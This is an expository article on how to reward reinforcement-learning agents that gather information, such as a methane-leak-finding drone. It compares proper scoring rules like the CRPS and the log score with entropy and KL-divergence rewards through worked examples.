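# Rewarding an information-gathering agent when the true answer is unknown: proper scoring rules and information-theoretic rewards

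## What an active-sampling agent does and why its reward is hard to define

An active-sampling agent is a computer program that decides which measurements to take to estimate a quantity it cannot observe directly. It often steers a robot or an instrument. Statisticians study this task as optimal experimental design, a field that Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace from early twentieth-century agricultural trials to present-day machine learning. Such an agent can be built using reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward.

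The designer has to supply the agent's reward. In a game, the reward can be the score. An active-sampling agent produces an estimate, and checking it requires the true value, which the agent is trying to find. Designers can use two kinds of reward. A truth-based reward compares the agent's estimate with the true value, so somebody must know that value, at least during training. It can be based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a probability distribution lies from the true value. A label-free reward uses only the agent's own probabilities and its observations. It can be based on KL divergence or entropy, two measures from information theory.

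### The measurement loop

*Actively inferring methane sources with drones* (van Hove, Aalstad and Pirk, 2026) simulates a drone looking for a methane leak in a square of 330 by 330 metres. The operators want to know the position of the source and its emission rate in kilograms per hour. The gas is invisible, the wind gusts, and the sensor measures the concentration only at the drone's current position.

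The unknown value is called the target quantity, θ, and its actual value is θ*. In the simulation, θ consists of five numbers: the emission rate, the source's two coordinates, and the wind's mean speed and direction. The wind matters only because knowing it makes the other estimates more robust.

The loop begins with a prior, the probability distribution over θ before the agent has any data. The drone's prior is uniform, so every value within set bounds starts out equally probable. The agent's belief bₜ is its distribution over θ after t measurements, so the prior is b₀.

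Next the agent chooses an action aₜ. The drone can move one step north, south, east or west, go up or down, or stay where it is. The agent then receives an observation yₜ₊₁. For the drone, this is a gas concentration, a wind speed and a wind direction. To learn from these readings, the agent needs a measurement model, p(y | θ, a), which gives the probability of each reading for each value of θ and each action. The drone's model combines a formula for how wind carries and spreads gas with a description of the noise.

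Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, the posterior:

bₜ₊₁(θ) = p(yₜ₊₁ | θ, aₜ) × bₜ(θ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ)

The denominator is the average probability of the reading over all values of θ, weighted by the old belief, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose that only two leak rates are possible, 1 and 4 kilograms per hour, each with probability one half. The model gives the observed reading a probability of 0.1 under the small leak and 0.4 under the large one. Multiplying each by one half gives 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each product by this sum gives a posterior of 20% for the small leak and 80% for the large one.

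With five continuous unknowns, this sum becomes an integral that nobody can solve exactly, so van Hove and colleagues approximate the belief with a particle filter, which holds 1,000 weighted candidate values of θ. After each new reading, the filter multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that reading given that candidate. It periodically replaces improbable candidates with new ones near the probable ones.

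The posterior becomes the prior for the next measurement, and the agent chooses again until its budget runs out. The drone's budget is 27, 54 or 108 steps, which represents battery life. One complete run is an episode, and its final belief is b_T, where T is the number of measurements.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its next measurement. It takes in the current belief, along with anything else that bears on the choice, such as the drone's position. Huan and colleagues point out that a good choice can also depend on how many measurements remain, even when the belief is the same. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode:

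G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Some designers multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so that early rewards count for more. The return of a single episode depends partly on luck, because both θ* and the noise vary between episodes. The goal of reinforcement learning is therefore to find the policy with the highest average return. The loop does not determine what rₜ should be.

### Why an ordinary reward does not fit

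In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the state of the world and on the action. For example, a robot might be rewarded for being at its charging station or penalized for using fuel. A leak-finding drone rewarded in this way for high gas readings can collect them in the middle of a plume without learning where the plume starts. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), who study the same kind of search in *Distill-Belief*, warn that an agent with such a reward can chase passing peaks without reliably reducing its uncertainty. Van Hove and colleagues found that locating the source precisely requires some samples from slightly upwind of it, where there is little gas.

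Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues give a clearer example in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. An agent must find out where an object is hidden. If it has searched every location but one without finding the object, it knows where the object is. Its success depends entirely on what it knows, which a reward based only on the current state and action cannot measure.

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual formalism for hidden states, converts a reward on states into a reward on beliefs by averaging over the states, weighted by their probability. Suppose an object is in either the left or the right box, and the reward is L if it is on the left and R if it is on the right. An agent that is certain gets L or R, and an undecided agent, which considers both boxes equally likely, gets (L + R)/2. This average cannot be lower than both L and R, so no choice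 of L and R rewards both certain beliefs more than the undecided one.

Designers can avoid this problem by having the agent finish with a guess about the box, rewarding a correct guess with 1 and a wrong one with 0. The expected reward of the best guess is then the probability of the likelier box, which is 0.5 for the undecided agent and 1 for an agent certain of either box. Medical diagnosis fits this pattern, with a final verdict after the tests. Araya-López and colleagues point out that designers often separate gathering information from using it, although one could argue that every search for information serves some later decision and that a well-posed problem would reward only that decision. In one of their examples, a robot explores an unfamiliar area, and nobody can yet say how to react to what it finds. They instead define the reward directly on the belief, and show that existing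 planning algorithms need only limited changes if the reward is convex in the belief, which roughly means high near certainty and low in between.

Guessing has another drawback for the present purpose. Someone has to know the right answer in order to mark the guess.

### Entropy, KL divergence, calibration and misspecified models

A simple example introduces the terms for judging whether one belief is better than another. Someone rolls a die and covers it with a cup. The target quantity is the face on top.

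Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. When all six faces of a die are equally probable, it is 2.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a helper peeks at the die and reports that the number is even, three equally probable faces remain and the entropy falls to 1.58 bits. At certainty it is zero. Van Hove and colleagues prefer entropy to the more familiar variance, because variance can mislead when a belief has several separate peaks. For example, a belief split evenly between 1 and 6 has a variance of 6.25, more than twice the 2.92 of a belief spread evenly over all six faces, even though it leaves only two possible answers. Its entropy is lower, at 1 bit compared with 2.58. For continuous quantities such as a leak rate, differential entropy serves the same purpose.

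Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence from the belief before the helper's report to the belief after it is 1 bit. This equals the fall in entropy because the first belief was uniform; in other cases the two numbers can differ. KL divergence is never negative, and it is not symmetric. Swapping the two beliefs here makes it infinite, because the narrower belief gives zero probability to faces that are possible under the wider one.

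None of these calculations uses the face on top. If the helper misread the die and it shows a 3, the entropy still falls by 1 bit and the KL divergence is still 1 bit, even though the updated belief gives the true face zero probability.

Calibration measures how well an agent's stated probabilities match the truth over many cases. Of all the events to which a calibrated agent gives an 80% chance, about 80% happen. Tsivlidou, McQuilkin and colleagues (2026), in *Methane emission quantification using UAV-based mass balance*, checked the calibration of drone estimates by flying drones near metered releases of methane. If errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the estimate should contain the true rate about 68% of the time. Theirs contained it in 46% of cases. When they extended the upper end of each interval to allow for gas near the ground,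 below the drone's lowest pass, the share rose to 72%. This improved calibration but not accuracy, because the estimates themselves did not change. Calibration also doesn't show that an agent has learned anything. Someone who gives each face of a fair die a one-in-six chance on every roll is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about how any particular roll will land.

A misspecified model is a prior or measurement model that does not match how the data arise. Suppose the helper reports odd or even correctly only 80% of the time. An agent that knows this leaves 20% of its probability on the odd faces after hearing "even", and its entropy drops by 0.28 bits. An agent that assumes the helper is always right rules out the odd faces, and its entropy drops by a full bit. If the reward were computed from entropy alone, the second agent would earn more, even though it is certain of the wrong answer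 to "odd or even" one time in five.

The drone simulation generates readings from the same measurement model that the agent uses in Bayes' rule, so the model is correct by construction. Outdoors, it is an approximation. The plume formula assumes a constant leak, but when van Hove and colleagues flew a real drone over a leaking borehole in Svalbard, they saw intermittent bubbles and sharp peaks in the gas readings, both signs of an unsteady source. *CIG-RL* (2026), a study of learned search for gas sources, notes that severe noise can also bias an agent's belief toward a wrong source.

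### Who knows the true value, and when

Which rewards a designer can use depends on when, if ever, θ* becomes available.

In a simulator, the true answer is available from the start. For each training episode, van Hove and colleagues draw a leak rate, a source position and a wind at random from fixed ranges, and the program generates the drone's readings from them. The policy never receives the true values, but the code that computes the reward can use them, so the designer can choose either a truth-based or a label-free reward. After training, the policy needs only the belief and the drone's position, so a policy trained on a truth-based reward can still guide a drone where nobody knows the answer. *Using reinforcement learning to improve drone-based inference of greenhouse gas fluxes* (van Hove, Aalstad and Pirk, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, notes that a CRPS reward is an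 obstacle if the drone should keep learning in the field, but not if training runs offline on synthetic data.

Labelled recordings can be used instead of a simulator to train an agent. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained to choose among cameras in a shopping mall to track a person's position. The data included the correct positions, and the agent earned a reward for each correct prediction. The paper uses "unknown" only for variables that, like this position, are available in training but not afterwards, and "hidden" for variables that are never available.

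Sometimes the true answer becomes available only after a delay. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight commercial systems at a site in France where engineers released methane at metered rates. The participants knew neither the rates nor the release points. They had four weeks to submit their estimates, and received the true rates only after everyone taking part in the same week had submitted. A designer in this position can compute a truth-based reward for the final belief, but only long after the episode has ended, so any reward needed during the flight has to be label-free.

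True answers that arrive late are also scarce. The French schedule provided 40 releases a week. At that pace, the 25,000 episodes used to train the simulated drone would take about twelve years. Such releases are far better suited to checking a trained agent than to training one. Several participants did find faults in their own data collection or analysis once they saw the true rates.

The true leak rate at the Svalbard borehole was unknown. The analysis estimated it at 2.2 ± 0.6 kilograms per hour, but that estimate is itself a summary of a posterior. An agent learning from flights like these would have only label-free rewards, which can measure whether its belief has narrowed but not whether it has narrowed around the right value.

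## Rewarding accuracy: proper scoring rules and the CRPS

When the true value θ* is available, a designer can reward the agent for how well its belief matches that value, using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability distribution and the true value into a number. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to grade probability forecasts, and the same formulas can grade a belief about a leak rate. Sign conventions differ. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats every score as a reward, so higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats every score as a penalty. The CRPS is usually stated as a penalty, while the log score, in its plainest form, is a reward.

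### Why an improper score rewards exaggeration

An obvious reward is the probability that the agent gave to the true answer, but this can reward exaggeration. Suppose a drone believes there is an 80% chance that a leak is large (4 kilograms per hour) and a 20% chance that it is small (1 kilogram per hour). If the drone reports this belief, it gets 0.8 if the leak is large and 0.2 if it is small, so it expects an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it instead claims to be certain that the leak is large, it gets 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so it expects an average of 0.80.

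Statisticians call this reward the linear score. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is the squared gap between the stated probability q of a large leak and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the leak is large and 0 if it is small. For an agent whose real probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nothing the agent states can change p(1 − p). The other part, (q − p)², is zero only if q equals p, so the agent does best by stating its real probability. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, has the same property. This table shows what an agent with an 80% belief can expect from four different statements:

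| Stated chance of a large leak | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The general definition covers any kind of distribution. Let S(c, b) be the average penalty for stating the distribution c when θ* follows the distribution b. The scoring rule is proper if

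S(b, b) ≤ S(c, b) for every b and c

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when c is the same as b. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of this idea to John McCarthy in 1956, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

A reward of 1 for correctly guessing which box holds an object, and 0 for a wrong guess, is proper but not strictly proper. An agent that thinks the left box has a 60% chance gets the same reward if it claims 99%, because its guess doesn't change. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* that the squared distance between the belief's mean and the truth has a similar weakness. A belief split evenly between 1 and 5 kilograms per hour gets the same score as certainty of 3, because both have a mean of 3.

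An active-sampling agent's policy normally chooses only the measurements, and Bayes' rule determines the belief the agent reports. Overconfidence can still enter through the software that approximates Bayes' rule. For example, a particle filter can collapse onto too few candidate values, or a designer can set the assumed sensor noise too low. A designer who tuned that software to an improper score would mistake the overconfidence for an improvement.

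Gneiting and Raftery measured how far such tuning can go wrong, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each 48-hour forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model. They converted the five results into a normal distribution with the same average and r times the standard deviation. The runs were too similar, and the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread, so a sensible r is above one. The CRPS was best at r = 1.62 and the log score at r = 2.41. The linear score was best at r = 0.05, which would make already overconfident forecasts close to certain.

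### The two forms of the CRPS

The Brier score grades a single yes-or-no statement, whereas a leak rate can take any value. The CRPS closes this gap by turning a belief about a number into a yes-or-no statement at every possible threshold. For a threshold x, the statement is "θ is at most x". The belief gives it a probability F(x), called the cumulative distribution. The truth makes the statement false for every x below θ* and true from θ* upwards, so its graph is a step from 0 to 1 at θ*. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps between the two curves:

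CRPS(b, θ*) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{θ* ≤ x})² dx

The symbol 1{θ* ≤ x} stands for the step. Gneiting and Raftery cite Matheson and Winkler (1976) and Hersbach (2000) for this formula. The CRPS has since become the most commonly used score for probability forecasts of a number, according to Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024, *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*).

With the drone's 80% belief that the leak is large, F(x) is 0 below 1 kilogram per hour, 0.2 between 1 and 4, and 1 from 4 upwards. If the leak is large, the step is at 4, so the curves differ by 0.2 between 1 and 4 and the CRPS is 0.2² × 3 = 0.12. If the leak is small, the step is at 1, so the curves differ by 0.8 over the same range and the CRPS is 0.8² × 3 = 1.92.

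For any belief with a finite mean, an equivalent formula replaces the integral with two average distances:

CRPS(b, θ*) = E|X − θ*| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the belief, and E is the average over such draws. The term E|X − θ*| is the average distance between the belief and the truth, which falls when the belief moves towards θ* or tightens around it. Used alone as the penalty, this term would be improper, because the agent with the 80% belief would expect a penalty of 0.96 for stating that belief but only 0.60 for claiming to be certain of the large leak.

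Subtracting the term ½ E|X − X′| corrects this by reducing the penalty for a belief spread over more than one answer. For the 80% belief, the term is 0.48, which lowers the honest agent's expected penalty from 0.96 to 0.48. A claim of certainty has no spread, so the term is zero and the expected penalty stays at 0.60. The agent now does better by reporting honestly. If the formula subtracted all of E|X − X′| instead of half, an agent with a normal belief could improve its score without limit by reporting a wider one.

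When the belief is a single value, the spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A designer can therefore use the CRPS, in kilograms per hour, to compare an agent that gives a full distribution with one that gives only a best estimate.

### Calculating it for a normal belief and for samples

For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give an exact formula. With the sign changed to make it a penalty, it is

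CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], where z = (θ* − μ)/σ

Here z is the error in standard deviations, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. An estimate that equals the true value scores 0.23σ, one that is off by one standard deviation scores 0.60σ, and one that is off by two scores 1.45σ. If the true value follows the believed distribution, the average score is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This average is the expected penalty calculated from the belief itself, and it is called the belief's generalised entropy under the CRPS.

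Many agents hold their belief as a set of samples, for which no such formula exists. The form with average distances needs only the samples themselves. For n equally weighted samples x₁ to xₙ,

CRPS ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − θ*| − (1/(2n²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For samples of 1, 2 and 4 and a true value of 3, the average distance to the truth is 4/3. Half the average distance over the nine ordered pairs of samples is 12/18, or 2/3, and subtracting this from 4/3 gives a CRPS of 2/3. In a particle filter, whose candidates have unequal weights, each distance to the truth is multiplied by the candidate's weight, and each distance between two candidates by the product of their weights. A filter with 1,000 candidates has a million ordered pairs, but sorting the candidates first avoids going through every pair.

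The double sum includes the zero distance between each sample and itself, so on average it underestimates the spread of the distribution the samples came from by a fraction 1/n. This slightly favours sets of samples that are too narrow. For independent samples, dividing by 2n(n − 1) instead of 2n² corrects the bias. The correction is 1% of the spread term for the 100 samples that van Hove and colleagues used in their 2023 drone study, and would be 20% for an ensemble of five.

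The CRPS scores a forecast of a single number, but the methane drone estimates five. Gneiting and Raftery describe a generalisation, the energy score, which replaces the absolute differences with straight-line distances between points in several dimensions. Metres and kilograms per hour have no common scale, so a designer who uses the energy score has to decide how many metres of position error are as bad as an error of 1 kilogram per hour. Adding up a separate CRPS for each quantity requires the same decision.

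### How the log score differs

The log score of a belief is log b(θ*), the logarithm of the probability or probability density at the true value. Like the CRPS, it is strictly proper, so both scores rate an exactly correct belief best on average. But real beliefs are approximations, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score can affect which agent is rated higher.

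The CRPS and the log score differ in their units. The CRPS of a leak estimate is in kilograms per hour, and converting to grams multiplies it by 1,000. The log score has no physical unit, but for a continuous quantity the same conversion lowers every log score by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, so only differences between log scores are meaningful.

The CRPS also depends on how far the wrong answers are from the truth. Suppose the leak is 4 kilograms per hour and two agents each gave this value a 20% chance. One put the remaining 80% on 5 kilograms per hour, the other on 20. Their log scores are identical, but their CRPS values are 0.64 and 10.24. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. He also showed that, under some regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that works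 this way. Gneiting and Raftery consider his premise debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that reflect distance. Their argument is reasonable for a leak estimate, because an estimate of 5 would mislead a repair crew less than an estimate of 20.

In practice, the CRPS and the log score differ most when a belief gives the truth almost no probability. If an agent is certain that the leak is 1 kilogram per hour and it is 4, the CRPS is 3 and the log score is minus infinity. If the centre of a normal belief with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves from the true value to a point 1 kilogram per hour away, the CRPS rises from 0.02 to 0.94, while the log score drops from 1.4 to −48.6. This is why choosing r by the log score gave a large value in the pressure forecasts. In some cases the five runs had almost no spread, and only a large r prevented enormous penalties.

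In reinforcement learning, one such episode can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in the average return. Capping the penalty prevents this, but it makes the score improper for beliefs close to certainty, because an agent that already risks the maximum penalty risks no larger one by claiming certainty. The log score also needs a density at θ*, so the designer must smooth a finite set of samples before scoring it.

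The CRPS has weaknesses too. It penalises a near miss only lightly, even if the agent has ruled out the right answer. When the true rate is 4 kilograms per hour, an agent that is certain of 4.1 scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.23 for a normal belief centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If ruling out the truth is dangerous in itself, the log score is the better choice. The CRPS also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the leak is 10 kilograms per hour, one agent is certain of 4 and another is certain of 18. Their errors are 6 and 8, so the first agent scores better. On a natural logarithmic scale, which might seem sensible for rates that vary enormously, the errors are 0.92 and 0.59, so the second agent scores better. A change of scale shifts all log scores for the same true value by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order.

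### Negative CRPS as a reward

A reinforcement learning agent maximises its reward, but a lower CRPS is better, so designers put a minus sign in front of the score. In the 2023 study, van Hove and colleagues simulated a drone measuring a carbon dioxide source at a known location and gave it a reward of r = −CRPS after each of its 16 observations. They chose this reward as the benchmark for the others because it favours the kind of belief they wanted, one with little bias and little spread. The reward reaches its maximum of zero only when every sample equals the true value.

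Neither narrowness nor a good position is enough without the other. The table gives the CRPS of normal beliefs about a leak rate, in kilograms per hour:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Centred on the truth | Centred 1 kilogram per hour away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Narrowing a belief centred on the truth always raises the reward. If the belief is centred 1 kilogram per hour from the truth, narrowing it raises the reward only until the standard deviation falls to about 1.2 kilograms per hour, and narrowing it further lowers the reward.

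The reward can also fall after a sensible measurement. Suppose the leak is large, at 4 kilograms per hour, but the agent considers 1 and 4 equally likely. Its reward is −0.75. It then takes a reading that indicates the right leak rate 80% of the time. After a correct reading, it gives the large leak an 80% chance and its reward rises to −0.12. After a wrong one, it gives the small leak an 80% chance and its reward falls to −1.92. The average is −0.48, so the measurement was worth taking, even though it lowers the reward one time in five. The belief is equally narrow in both cases, and only a comparison with θ* can distinguish them. This comparison makes the reward noisier, so the learning algorithm has to average over many episodes to find out which measurements help.

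Some episodes are also harder than others, whatever the agent does. A designer can subtract the CRPS of the prior from that of the current belief, so that the reward measures improvement since the start. The subtracted amount depends only on θ*, not on anything the agent has learned, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding such a term does not affect propriety. Dividing by the prior's score is riskier because the divisor can vary with θ*, which gives some true values more weight than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which meteorologists calculate by a similar division, are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper.

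A reward given at every step can still be proper. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, study language-model agents that state their chance of completing a task after each step. They prove that, for a fixed policy, a sum of strictly proper scores with fixed positive weights is strictly proper. Their proof concerns a yes-or-no outcome, but the same reasoning applies to the CRPS, because reporting beliefs honestly minimises the expected penalty at each step separately.

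### Why a simulator can supply θ*

A simulator can supply the θ* that a CRPS reward needs because, as with the methane drone, it generates the readings from that value. In *Noise, Denoise, Correct*, Takao, Bellchambers and colleagues (2026) test a method for reconstructing a fluid's initial motion in the same way. They choose an initial state, simulate how it evolves, and give the method only a coarse, noisy picture of the result. They can then calculate the CRPS of each reconstruction because they know the true initial state.

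The reward is only as relevant as the true values that the simulator produces. In the 2023 drone study, the true flux was always between 200 and 300 milligrams of carbon dioxide per square metre per second, while the prior had a median of 100 and about a tenth of its probability in that range. The CRPS reward therefore trained the drone to correct a prior that was usually too low. It could not prepare the drone for fluxes, winds or sensor faults that the simulator never generated.

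θ* is usually unknown in the field. A designer could use an independent estimate of the leak instead, but that estimate has its own errors, and a reward based on it would teach the agent to reproduce them. Some tasks provide a later observation against which to score a prediction, but estimating a hidden leak rate generally does not. In their next study, *Guiding drones by information gain*, van Hove, Aalstad and Pirk (2024) trained the drone on the entropy of its belief. Their simulator held the true values, but they used them only to grade the result. A flight counted as a success if the final belief gave at least a 50% chance to the correct one of 605 combinations of location and emission rate.

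## Rewarding information: KL divergence and posterior entropy

A designer who does not know θ* can still reward an agent for how its measurements change its belief. Statisticians had this idea long before reinforcement learning. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) adapted Claude Shannon's work on communication to measure how much someone with a prior learns from an experiment. The measure suits experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians use it to design experiments and to develop priors and measurement models, according to *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010).

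MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought such measures to machine learning, scoring each candidate measurement by how informative it is expected to be. The score depends on which quantities the designer wants information about. Van Hove and colleagues, for example, define entropy over all five of their methane drone's unknowns, so the drone earns reward for learning about the wind as well as the leak. MacKay warned that all such scores assume the true explanation is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and that this may be their main weakness.

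### Three rewards computed from the belief

The entropy of a belief about a continuous quantity is

H(b) = −∫ b(θ) ln b(θ) dθ

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Three different rewards can follow a measurement that turns the prior bₜ into the posterior bₜ₊₁:

- Negative posterior entropy: −H(bₜ₊₁)
- Entropy reduction: H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)
- KL divergence: KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ bₜ) = ∫ bₜ₊₁(θ) ln [bₜ₊₁(θ) / bₜ(θ)] dθ

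Negative posterior entropy depends only on how narrow the final belief is. Entropy reduction measures how much narrower the belief has become. KL divergence measures how much the belief has changed, so it is also positive when a belief moves without narrowing. If an agent gives two hypotheses probabilities of 25% and 75%, and new evidence swaps those probabilities, the entropy does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.55 nats.

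"Information gain" is ambiguous. Van Hove and colleagues use it to mean entropy reduction. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, use it to mean the KL divergence, which they use to train a policy to find the source of a contaminant. Reversing the order of the two beliefs in the divergence gives a different reward, KL(bₜ ‖ bₜ₊₁), which Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014) propose in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*.

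Kulick and colleagues also explain why low entropy is a plausible goal. An agent would ideally minimise the KL divergence between the true distribution of θ and its own belief, but it cannot calculate this divergence because the true distribution is what it is trying to find. If θ has a single true value, the true distribution has very low entropy, so it seems reasonable to aim for a belief with low entropy too. But in the misread die example, the belief had low entropy and was wrong.

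### One measurement, three possible readings

Suppose a gas pipe is leaking, and θ is the position of the leak in metres from a valve. The agent's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A sensor measures the position directly, with normal noise that also has standard deviation 10. The leak is at the valve, so θ* is 0.

The prior and the sensor are equally precise, so Bayes' rule puts the posterior mean halfway between 0 and the reading. It also halves the variance, which lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 7.07 whatever the reading is. The entropy of a normal belief with standard deviation σ is ln σ + 1.42, so every reading lowers the entropy by ln(10/7.07) = 0.347 nats, or half a bit.

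The KL divergence also depends on the means. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and a normal posterior with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, it is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₀²) − ½ + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²)

*Optimizing Data for Modeling Neuronal Responses* uses the version of this formula for several unknowns to score different ways of collecting data, and notes that the result rises when the mean moves or the belief becomes more precise. In the pipe example, the terms that contain only the standard deviations add up to 0.097 nats. The last term is zero after a reading of 0, and 15²/200 = 1.125 nats after a reading of 30, which moves the mean by 15 metres.

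| Reading (m) | Posterior mean (m) | Entropy reduction (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | CRPS before (m) | CRPS after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.097 | 2.34 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.347 | 0.222 | 2.34 | 3.01 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.347 | 1.22 | 2.34 | 11.1 |

The reading of 30 earns the agent more than twelve times as much KL reward as the reading of 0, yet it makes the CRPS almost five times worse than before the measurement. Entropy reduction is the same for all three readings, so it does not identify the harmful one either.

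The sensor is off by 30 metres or more only about 0.3% of the time. If the leak were 15 metres from the valve instead, a reading of 30 would be much less unusual. The KL reward would still be 1.22 nats, because the two beliefs would be unchanged, but the CRPS would fall from 9.94 to 1.65. *Near-optimal experimental design for model selection in systems biology* describes a high KL divergence as a sign that data strongly revise a researcher's belief. Such data are valuable when they correct an error, but an agent earns a KL reward for any change in belief, including a mistaken one.

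On average, the KL reward equals the entropy reduction. Before the measurement, the agent expects readings with a standard deviation of 14.1 metres, which combines its own uncertainty with the sensor's noise. Over those readings, the squared shift in the mean averages 50 square metres, which adds 50/200 = 0.25 nats to the fixed 0.097, for an average reward of 0.347 nats. But the KL reward has a standard deviation of 0.354 nats across readings, while the entropy reduction is the same for every reading. In this case, a learning algorithm would need more episodes to estimate the measurement's value from KL rewards than from entropy reductions.

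The prior in this example also happens to be centred on the leak, so almost half of all readings make the belief less accurate. When the leak position is instead drawn from the prior, the measurement lowers the average CRPS from 5.64 to 3.99 metres.

### Readings that raise the entropy

Entropy can also rise after a measurement. Suppose a drone assigns an 80% chance to a large leak and 20% to a small one, then takes a reading that indicates the right size 80% of the time. If the reading indicates a small leak, it offsets the drone's earlier evidence and leaves the two sizes equally likely.

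| Reading indicates | Chance of this reading | New probability of a large leak | Entropy reduction (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large leak | 68% | 94% | 0.277 | 0.081 |
| Small leak | 32% | 50% | −0.193 | 0.223 |
| Average | | | 0.126 | 0.126 |

Entropy reduction penalizes the drone when the reading contradicts its belief, even if the leak really is small and the reading has corrected a mistake. KL divergence is never negative, so the contradictory reading earns a reward, which is larger than the reward for the confirming reading. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* notes that a single observation may fail to reduce uncertainty, but the average posterior entropy never exceeds the prior entropy, so entropy reduction is also never negative on average.

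A KL reward cannot penalise an agent for becoming less certain. If the standard deviation of a normal belief doubles while its mean stays the same, the reward is 0.81 nats. Van Hove and colleagues observed that their particle filter sometimes widened the drone's belief after an uninformative reading, as a side effect of how the filter moves its candidate values. Such widening lowers an entropy-reduction reward, but it would raise a KL reward calculated from the beliefs before and after it.

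A single formula gives the gap between the two rewards:

KL(bₜ₊₁ ‖ bₜ) − [H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)] = ∫ [bₜ(θ) − bₜ₊₁(θ)] ln bₜ(θ) dθ

If the agent averages its posterior over all the readings it expects, weighted by their probability, it gets its prior back. The right-hand side is then zero, so the two averages in the table agree. This shared average is the expected information gain, also called the mutual information between θ and the reading. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) proposes a replacement but acknowledges that mutual information is still the standard measure.

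Kulick and colleagues use this equality to show that an agent choosing one measurement will make the same choice whether it maximises the expected KL divergence or the expected negative posterior entropy. The two scores differ only by the prior entropy H(bₜ), which is the same for every option because it is fixed before the agent chooses.

The right-hand side is also zero for every individual reading if the prior is uniform, because ln bₜ is then the same everywhere. KL divergence then equals entropy reduction and differs from negative posterior entropy only by a constant, the entropy of the uniform prior. The methane drone starts with a uniform prior, so the total fall in the entropy of its belief during a flight equals the KL divergence from its first belief to its last. KL divergence and entropy reduction can still give different rewards for individual steps, because the belief is no longer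 uniform after the first informative reading.

### Units, scales and the missing lower limit

Differential entropy has no lower limit, unlike the entropy of a die roll, which cannot fall below zero. Each halving of a normal belief's standard deviation lowers its differential entropy by 0.693 nats, so the entropy approaches minus infinity as the belief narrows to a point. An entropy of zero has no special meaning either. For example, a normal belief about a position measured in metres has zero entropy when its standard deviation is 24 centimetres.

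Differential entropy also depends on the units. The prior in the pipe example has an entropy of 3.72 nats in metres and −3.19 nats in kilometres. Changing the units shifts the prior and posterior entropies by the same amount, so the entropy reduction remains 0.347 nats. But if the agent decides when to stop and its reward is negative posterior entropy, the shift can affect its behaviour. At about this level of uncertainty, the agent would lose more than 3 nats for each additional measurement if entropy is calculated in metres, which encourages it to stop early. In kilometres, it would gain more than 3 nats each time, which encourages it to continue.

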